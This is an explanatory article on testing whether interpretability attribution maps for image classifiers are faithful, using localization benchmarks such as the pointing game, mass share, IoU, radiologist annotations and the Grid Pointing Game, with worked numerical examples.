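# Testing whether interpretability explanations are faithful with ground-truth localization

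## What an explanation of a model claims and what makes it faithful

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output through many layers of arithmetic with learned numbers called weights. Anyone with access to a network can read every weight, but the weights do not directly show which part of a photograph led to the answer "dog". Many interpretability methods therefore produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to express how much that part mattered to the output. For an image, the map is usually a heatmap over the pixels.

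Ground-truth localization checks such maps on cases where researchers believe they know the right location, for example because someone has drawn a box around the dog. They measure how well the map agrees with that location. What a good result proves depends on what the scores mean and on why the box should count as the right answer.

### What the methods compute

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to predict an investor's capital after ten years, with w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 10. An investor who puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000.

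One natural score for an input is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. In a linear model the gradients are the weights, here 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks almost ten times as important. Another natural score is gradient times input, which gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment looks more than ten times as important. Neither score is wrong, because the gradient shows where an extra dollar would earn most and gradient times input shows where the existing capital came from.

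Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient map to large image classifiers. The map shows the magnitude of the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which one backward pass computes for all pixels. However, the gradient describes how the score changes only very close to the given input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though x is the only thing that raised the output.

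Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, this gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Occlusion scores features without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey patch across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a single feature, the score is f(x) minus the output with that feature set to zero.

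*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it fed into the unit above, and the shares in every layer add up to the original score. Ancona and colleagues proved that a standard version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU.

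Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), runs the backward pass for the gradient, except that at each ReLU it zeroes the signal wherever the forward activation or the backward signal is negative. This produces cleaner pictures, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method cannot identify evidence against a class.

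*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which has a grid of activations Aₖ for each learned pattern k. It averages the gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ over the grid to get a weight ωₖ, then computes the heatmap ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ). The heatmap is blurry because the grid has few cells.

With a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion all agree on a linear model. They disagree once features interact, because one number per feature cannot record a joint effect separately. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the features on, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey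 such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

It can be unclear which question a saliency map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" The answers can involve different pixels in the same photograph.

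### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of ground truth

The field's standard example of a classifier that relies on the wrong feature also involves huskies. Wang and colleagues describe a model, originally from Ribeiro and colleagues, that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Snow here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

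Suppose two methods explain one of this model's answers, and one map highlights the snow while the other highlights the animal's muzzle. Most people would find the muzzle map more convincing, but it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. By these definitions, the snow map is faithful but implausible.

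Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject improvements in users' decisions as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a text classifier whose explainer highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the classifier did.

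The right answer can likewise be defined in two ways. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not they should. These can be called data-level and model-level ground truth, and only the model-level kind can settle whether a map is faithful. For the husky photograph, the data-level answer is the animal, because it makes the label correct, while the model-level answer is the snow.

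A box drawn around the labelled object records where the object is, which is a fact about the data and not about the model. Tests such as the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls on the object, therefore assume that the model has learned to use the object. Simonyan and colleagues wrote in 2013 that one can expect the high-gradient pixels to correspond to the object's location. This probably often holds, but when Sundararajan and colleagues tested a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their map also marked pixels on the leaf. The method might be wrong, or the network might have used the leaf, and the box cannot be used to tell which. Expert knowledge has the same limitation. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) discusses a study that compared attributions for a cancer-prediction model with established science, and objects that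 a model can perform well by using other signals.

### Why ordinary models have no answer key

The weights of a network trained on natural data determine its output for any input, but they do not show which features mattered for a particular input, so there is no known answer against which to check an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers instead judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and how the results can vary across tasks and models.

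The problem partly remains even for a linear model. Researchers commonly treat its coefficients as the correct explanation for every input, but *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects that this answer key ignores the particular input. In the investment example, the key would be (1.05, 10), so gradient times input would be marked wrong even though it correctly reports that most of the capital came from the first investment. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly criticizes benchmarks that use gradients as the key, which are unsuitable for grading methods that divide up the output because those methods answer a different question.

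Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they considered could distinguish errors in the explanation method from errors in the model or damage done to the data, so they turned to axioms, including completeness. Axioms rule out some methods, but Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy them and still give no useful explanation.

### Perturbation tests

Most researchers have preferred to test the model by experiment. A perturbation test removes or alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the change in output. If painting out the snow in the husky photograph changes the label and painting out the muzzle does not, that is evidence that the model relies on the snow. The usual versions plot the class score as a curve. A deletion curve shows the score as pixels are removed in order of importance, and a steep fall suggests that the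 map is faithful. An insertion curve shows the score as pixels are restored to a blurred copy in the same order, and a steep rise suggests that the map is faithful.

A major advantage of these tests is that they need no human labels, but their results can depend on how many features the experimenter removes. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. They then blanked out pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output more at first, but from about the twentieth pixel onwards, following integrated gradients' ranking changed it more. They attribute this to occlusion capturing the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of pixels together. A test that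 removes one feature at a time is also partly circular when applied to occlusion, because occlusion defines a feature's importance as the effect of removing it.

The main weakness is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. No ordinary photograph has a flat grey rectangle where the snow should be. If the score drops, the cause may be the missing snow or the grey rectangle.

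Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. Hooker and colleagues deleted the high-scoring features from the data and retrained the model, so that the gaps were familiar to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in that test. But retraining replaces the model under study. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out that this can mislead when two features carry the same information and the original model used only the first. The retrained model can rely on the second without losing accuracy, and a correct explanation of the original model is then scored as wrong. Other researchers fill the gaps with realistic content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that perturbation results also depend on the size of the altered patches, what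 replaces them, and whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the true one.

A model can also be trained in advance to handle missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, trained on text with words masked out, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. This answers the objection only for models trained this way. For other models, the cleanest removals come from artificial data, where experimenters plant a feature themselves and can remove it without leaving a gap in the input.

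### Criteria that disagree

Clean removals would still leave open what to measure after the removal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take up three published criteria:

- Infidelity uses the attribution scores to predict how much the model's score will fall under various alterations of the input, and averages the squared error. Low is good.
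- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how much of the model's score is lost. Low is good.
- Comprehensiveness deletes the top-ranked features and measures how much is lost. High is good.

They then build a small model with four on-off features, whose score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of the score of 20 compare as follows, with infidelity computed over these single-feature removals.

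| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The three metrics rank the explanations differently because the features interact. Infidelity ranks A above both B and C, but sufficiency ranks B above A, and comprehensiveness ranks C above A. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank B and C differently. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of just 1 out of 20. Features 3 and 4 each look minor when removed alone, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points.

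Every number in the example is exact, so the three criteria disagree because they measure different quantities, not because of measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of important features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A faithfulness score has a definite meaning only once someone has decided which claim to test, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results.

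They base the choice on the purpose of the explanation, using the example of the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects gives 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use would remove all 4 points, and the notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

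Their account covers tests that alter inputs to a fixed model, not tests that retrain or edit the model. For the tests it covers, the account implies that an unqualified claim that a method "is faithful" is hard to interpret. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

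### The use that matters for safety

In AI safety, the purpose of an explanation is often to reveal that a model relies on something nobody expected. Shanklin and colleagues mention a common example, in which a developer uses the explanation of a wrong prediction to track down a spurious feature. An unfaithful map would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. The snow classifier is an easy case because anyone who looks through the photographs might guess that the snow matters. A much harder case is a model that behaves well unless the input contains a cue its developers never thought of. Nobody can draw a box around that cue in advance, and an auditor who discards maps that look odd may discard the faithful one.

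The auditor also has to be able to trust scores near zero, which imply that a feature did not matter. Occlusion can get this wrong even when it removes each feature cleanly. If either of two features is enough to trigger an output, removing only one does not change the output, so both features score zero.

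## The pointing game on labelled objects

The pointing game is one of the most common ways to check attribution maps against a known location. It counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the labelled object. The map's low scores don't affect the result, so the game cannot show whether an auditor could trust them.

### The original protocol

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the game to compare their own attribution method with earlier ones. They proceeded as follows:

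1. Take an image and a category of object that it contains, and compute the attribution map for that category's score. The category comes from the annotators, so the map may explain an answer that the classifier would not have given.
2. Find the highest point of the map.
3. Enlarge the annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels, and count a hit if the point lies on any marked object of that category.
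4. For each category, divide the hits by the hits plus the misses.
5. Average the results over all categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

They used two public photo collections, PASCAL VOC07, which has boxes around the objects, and MS COCO, which has exact outlines. They also reported results on a difficult subset, where objects of the chosen category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The table gives some of their results in percent. CNN-S and GoogleNet are two of the three convolutional networks they tested. The first row shows the result of always pointing at the middle of the image, without computing a map.

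| | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP on CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Gradient on GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Their best method on GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure "discriminativeness", or how well a map for one category avoids the other objects in a crowded scene. Their basic method resembles LRP but passes relevance only through positive weights. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, this method's elephant map still marked the zebra. Their best method therefore subtracts the map for an artificial "non-elephant" output, which removes what the two maps share and leaves mainly the elephant.

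A map can separate the elephant from the zebra in this way without showing which pixels the classifier used. In one of the paper's examples, the map for "father" concentrated on a child, and the paper treats this as a sign of what the classifier had learned about fathers. But when a map highlighted a faucet because faucets and sinks often appear together, the paper lists it as a failure. If the classifier recognises sinks partly by their faucets, that map is correct, even though the pointing game counts it as a miss.

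### Other ways to score the same map

Later researchers have scored more of the map than its highest point. Write aᵢ for the score of pixel i and R for the region taken as correct. The main alternatives are:

- Mass share is the sum of the positive aᵢ inside R, divided by the sum of the positive aᵢ in the whole image. With exact outlines in place of boxes, this measure also goes by the name Weighting Game.
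- Top-k share is the number of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie in R, divided by k.
- Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region H by keeping every pixel above a threshold. It is then |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a map of a tiny image has the following scores, with brackets around the four cells that belong to the object:

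```
0    0    3    5
0   [9]  [2]   5
0   [1]  [0]   5
0    0    0    0
```

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | The highest score, 9, is on the object | Hit |
| Mass share | (9 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 30 | 0.40 |
| Top-4 share | One of the cells scoring 9, 5, 5 and 5 is on the object | 0.25 |
| IoU, keeping cells above half the maximum | 1 shared cell / 7 covered cells | 0.14 |

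This map gets the maximum score in the pointing game, although 60% of its attribution lies off the object. The other results depend on the threshold and the treatment of negative values. IoU rises from 0.14 to 0.375 if the threshold keeps every cell above zero. Changing one of the 5s to −5 would raise the mass share from 0.40 to 0.48, but it would stay at 0.40 if absolute values were taken first, as some researchers do.

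The scores also depend on how the object is annotated. Suppose the four cells form a box around a chair, and the cell scoring 9 is a patch of wall visible between the chair's legs. Replacing the box with an exact outline would turn the hit into a miss and lower the mass share to 0.10. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image classifiers, uses pixel outlines for this reason.

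Mass share also favours large objects, because a uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the object fills. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the mass share by the region's share of the image, so that a uniform map scores 1. The object in the example covers a quarter of the image, so the corrected score is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6.

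These choices can change which method looks best. The contrastive method that scored highest in the pointing game did worse than its basic version when Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. Its boxes were wrong 57.0% of the time, against 38.7% for the basic version. The contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for a hit in the pointing game but makes the box too small.

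The threshold can have a similar effect. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) drew boxes from class activation maps, a close relative of Grad-CAM. On the same maps, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% of each map's range shrank the typical box from 5.9 to 2.1 times the size of the radiologists' box. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 52.7% to 58.8%, while the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 7.1%.

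### Centre bias, blurring, resolution and ties

People usually photograph things in the middle of the frame. This is why always pointing at the centre did slightly better on VOC07 than LRP on CNN-S, which scored 68.1%. Pointing at the centre uses neither the classifier nor the image, so 68.1% is a weaker result than it looks. The centre's score is considerably lower on the difficult subset and on COCO, but still well above zero.

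Centre bias can also inflate agreement between people. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) recorded where radiologists looked on chest X-rays. After a correction for centre bias, the correlation score between one radiologist's gaze and the average of the others was 0.028. Each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the others' than to a general tendency to look at the middle.

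The original protocol also made two adjustments for differences between maps. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so a single noisy pixel can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps from the gradient method and two others before finding their highest points, which slightly improved the scores. Their class activation maps were coarse, with only 7 cells across the shorter side, so each cell was 32 pixels wide when stretched over 224 pixels. The 15-pixel margin was meant to make the comparison fairer, but it has a large effect on small objects. It turns a box of 30 by 30 pixels into one of 60 by 60, with four times the area.

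The pointing game has a more recent problem with methods that give every pixel in a patch the same score. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and estimate each one's importance by switching them on and off in many combinations. The highest "point" on the resulting map is typically a region of about a thousand pixels. Quantus, a widely used software library for evaluating explanations, handles this tie by counting a hit if any of those pixels lies on the object.

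*Playing the Network Backward* measured how much this rule matters. It rescored the maps after picking one pixel at random from each set of tied maxima, and again after averaging every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells. The table shows hit rates in percent for ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

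| Method | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel at random | Common 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 96.1 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| LIME | 89.7 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| LRP-γ | 87.3 | 87.3 | 96.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| Gradient | 36.1 | 36.1 | 38.2 |

KernelSHAP leads LRP-γ by almost nine points under the usual rule and trails it by more than six on the common grid. The classifier, the images and the maps are the same in every column, so a published ranking of methods may depend largely on how the software handles ties. The common grid does not establish which ranking is right either, because averaging removes the fine detail that pixel-level methods are supposed to provide.

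### From a hit to faithfulness

Better scoring would still leave the question of whether the object is the right answer. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, use the example of a classifier that correctly says a photograph contains a baseball bat. It may have recognised the bat, or it may have seen a hitter and a glove and never used the bat at all. The annotators draw their box around the bat in either case, which gives four possibilities:

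| | Map peaks on the bat | Map peaks on the hitter or the glove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the bat | Hit, and the map is right | Miss, and the map is wrong |
| Classifier uses the hitter and glove | Hit, and the map is wrong | Miss, and the map is right |

The game scores maps correctly if the classifier uses the bat, but if it uses the hitter and glove, faithful maps fail and maps that wrongly highlight the bat pass. Kim and colleagues conclude that such tests don't separate whether the explanation is correct from whether the model is. They add that a model might rely on the glove only when a hitter is present and otherwise on the bat, so the region a map should highlight would vary between photographs.

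If a classifier relies on the labelled object in 70% of the test images and on the surroundings in the rest, a perfectly faithful method would score about 70%. A program that finds the most prominent object in any photograph, without using the classifier, might score close to 100%. A researcher who chose by hit rate would pick the program. This is a serious flaw for anyone looking for hidden shortcuts, because a method loses points each time it correctly highlights the surroundings.

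A box is a fair answer key when the model is known to use the object. The usual evidence for this is the model's accuracy on test images, but Kim and colleagues do not accept that as proof. A classifier that detects hitters instead of bats will still do well if nearly every bat in the test photographs appears with a hitter.

Changing the images gives better evidence. If the classifier still predicts "bat" when a bat lies alone on the grass, and stops doing so when someone edits the bat out of a photograph of a game, the box is a reasonable ground truth for that kind of photograph. Researchers who generate their own images can go further by making the surroundings useless for predicting the label.

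A hit in the pointing game supports only a coarse conclusion, because the object's box can also contain a shortcut. If a classifier recognizes dogs by their collars, a map that peaks on the dog's ear still scores a hit. The game also cannot test explanations of how several parts of an image work together, since it reduces each map to one point.

The results in *Playing the Network Backward* give some reason to doubt that the game ranks methods fairly, even when all of them explain the same model. The paper's new method has a temperature setting that controls how narrowly relevance concentrates on the strongest paths through the network. The paper varies this setting on ViT-B/16 and compares the mass share with a pixel-flipping score, the area under the first fifth of a deletion curve.

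| Temperature | Mass share (high is good) | Pixel flipping (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 |

The setting that agreed best with the outlines did worst of the three on pixel flipping. The same pattern appeared between methods. The version tuned for localization had the highest mass share of any method on this model, but established LRP rules had better flipping scores. Pixel flipping has the weaknesses of other perturbation tests, so these results are not proof that the sharper maps are less faithful. Still, a researcher who tunes a method to match human outlines should not assume that its faithfulness will improve too.

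### Radiologists' annotations as the answer key

Medical images look like a better setting for the game, because a radiologist can say where the disease is and a doctor may act on what the map shows. The best-known study, by Saporta and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The team tested how well seven common saliency methods located ten conditions on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the ground truth. Three other radiologists then marked the same images for comparison, and the maps located the findings less accurately than they did. The annotated images are now a public benchmark called CheXlocalize.

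Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 findings from that benchmark, using Grad-CAM and two classifiers of their own. The radiologists' chosen point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's highest point did so 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. The rate also varied widely between conditions. For DenseNet-121, it was 96.4% for an enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

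These gaps could come from bad maps or from classifiers that use something other than the disease. Some misses occur because the map is for a finding that the classifier did not report. When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the findings that DenseNet-121 had flagged on the benchmark X-rays, its hit rate rose from 54.1% to 68.7%, as expected if correct flags are based on the disease. For ViT-B/16, the rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. They consider Grad-CAM a weak explainer for that model because it agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

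For some networks, a map can be correct even when its peak misses the object. Chapagai and colleagues point out that when a network averages its last grid of activations before classifying, the class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. A peak outside the object's outline then correctly marks the grid cell that contributed most to the score. However, each cell responds to a wide area of the image, so the map does not identify the pixels responsible.

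Chest X-rays also have a form of centre bias, because the heart and lungs are always in roughly the same place. Qiu tested for this by turning each map into a box and comparing it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of its area overlapped the radiologist's box.

For an enlarged heart, a control box the same size as the class activation map's box was correct in every image. On the seven other findings, class activation maps from DenseNet-121 beat the best control on two, and Grad-CAM beat it on three. In stricter and looser versions of the comparison, with three classifiers, the number of findings on which the maps beat the control ranged from two to four. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8%, slightly below the 60.6% for its misplaced boxes.

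The control is hard to beat, but people can do it. When Qiu tested the radiologists' own markings the same way, they beat their controls on between four and seven of the seven or eight testable findings, depending on how he drew the boxes and which group's markings he used as ground truth. A map with a low score can also contain a real signal. Grad-CAM found only 13.1% of nodules, but whenever only one of the map and the control found the nodule, it was the map.

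A map that beats a misplaced box carries information about where the disease is, but that information need not come from the classifier. Qiu showed this with an anomaly map made without the classifier. A separate network, trained without disease labels, compared each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and scored how unusual it was. When an IoU of at least 0.1 counted as correct, boxes from this map were correct for 50.4% of findings on average, compared with 48.4% for class activation maps from the disease classifier and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. The anomaly map can't explain the classifier's decision, yet it localized disease about as well as two standard explanation methods.

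Qiu then multiplied the anomaly map by the class activation map, which raised the average to 59.8%. He also checked faithfulness by covering patches of the image and measuring how much the classifier's score changed. By that test, the combined map was the least faithful of the three he compared. It gained localization accuracy by adding information the classifier did not have.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

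A map that highlights the object might still help people even if it misrepresents the model. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each person saw an image with a classifier's prediction and confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. Some also saw an attribution map, from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that maximizes the class score. Others saw either a heatmap from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier, or three similar training images from the predicted class.

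On ImageNet photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, the average accuracy was as follows:

| What users saw besides the image and answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 |
| Confidence and the most noticeable object | 72.1 |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1 |

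The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant, so heatmaps that described the classifier gave no clear advantage over one that ignored it. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, users did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone (56.7% vs. 61.7%). Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often mark the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong.

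They then checked whether maps with better localization scores helped users more. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between pointing-game results and users' accuracy was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. For IoU it was 0.22. For every other combination of method and dataset, the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. This analysis covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, where users could be right by accepting every answer, so it could not show whether well-placed maps help people catch mistakes.

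Chapagai and colleagues studied mistakes directly, though without human readers. Doctors are often shown a heatmap beside a prediction on the assumption that they will notice when the heatmap highlights the wrong place. The researchers asked whether a computer could use the same cue to identify false alarms, in which a classifier reported a disease that was absent. For each heatmap, they computed the corrected mass share within the chest and compared this cue with the classifier's margin, which is how far its score lay above the threshold for reporting the disease.

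Each result is the probability that a randomly chosen correct report would score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the maps scored 0.484 for DenseNet-121 and 0.524 for ViT-B/16, while the margin scored 0.646 and 0.660. For DenseNet-121 at the hospitals in Hanoi, the maps improved to 0.618, but the margin was still higher at 0.685. Adding the maps to an error detector based on the model's confidence did not improve it by more than 0.011 at any hospital.

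In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting reports by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. A classifier can use the right part of a lung and still classify it wrongly, and a faithful map of that decision would look reasonable. The region in this study was also the whole chest area rather than the diseased part, so the test could detect only models that relied on areas well outside the relevant anatomy. The study still undermines the practical argument for showing doctors such maps as a warning, because a well-placed map was little or no evidence that the answer was correct.

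### The game in 2025 and 2026

Despite these problems, researchers use localization scores as evidence of how a model reaches its predictions. *ReViT-RF*, a 2026 system for classifying lung tumours in CT scans, uses IoU and the pointing game to assess the "reliability" of its Grad-CAM maps. The stated aim is to determine whether the model focuses on clinically relevant nodules or on irrelevant structures. The scores can show this only if Grad-CAM is already known to be faithful to the model.

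Another lung study from 2026, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports a pointing-game score of 0.91 and an average IoU of 0.72 on 912 images. It also reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy when they could see the maps. They had already read every scan without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading.

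Poor localization scores do not always change researchers' conclusions. A 2025 study of a cancer classifier, *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, found an average IoU of only 0.08 between Grad-CAM maps and the regions that experts had marked. The authors called this "partial but clinically relevant localization" and blamed the mismatch on Grad-CAM's coarseness. They also took a few well-placed example maps as confirmation that the model relied on real signs of disease. No result could have counted against the model if low overlap is blamed on the map while high overlap is taken as evidence for the model.

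The score fits the question better in other recent work. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) is a chest X-ray classifier that scores an image patch by patch, and its map comes from the scores that make up its answer. Its developers used the hit rate on CheXlocalize to compare this map with saliency methods. Because the map is part of the calculation, a hit is evidence of which part of the image the model relies on, and little doubt remains about whether the explanation is faithful.

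*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applied the CheXlocalize hit rate to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, and compared them with a convolutional network's saliency maps and with radiologists. The language models have to locate the disease, and the radiologists' outline is the correct answer for that task. Pointing to the right place shows that a language model can find the disease when prompted, but not that it used that part of the image when it made a diagnosis.

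## Grids of images with known right and wrong tiles

If a classifier recognizes baseball bats by the hitter and the glove, scoring its explanation map against a box around the bat wrongly penalizes the map for highlighting them. Researchers can avoid this by joining several photographs into a grid and counting the whole bat photograph as the correct region. A map then loses points only for highlighting the other photographs, which should have nothing to do with bats.

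### The Grid Pointing Game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used such grids to evaluate a new type of image classifier. Their test is now known as the Grid Pointing Game, and it works as follows:

1. Choose photographs that the classifier identifies correctly and confidently when it sees each one alone.
2. Join them into an n × n grid in which no class appears twice.
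3. Pick one of the classes and compute the attribution map for its score over the whole grid.
4. Set negative attributions to zero, then divide the attribution in that class's tile by the attribution in the whole grid.

Despite the name, the map's highest point plays no special role. The score is the mass share, with the tile as the correct region. Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has a bat in the top left tile, and the positive attributions for "bat" add up as follows:

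```
[6]   2
 1    1
```

The score is 6 / 10 = 0.6. A perfect map would score 1, and a map that spread its attribution evenly would score 1/n², which is 0.25 here. Böhle and colleagues used 3 × 3 grids, where that baseline is 0.11, so scores from grids of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Böhle and colleagues chose the images that the classifier scored highest for their correct class, 500 from one collection of small photographs and 250 from another. They did this because a classifier that cannot recognize a photograph may find no evidence in it for an explanation map to highlight.

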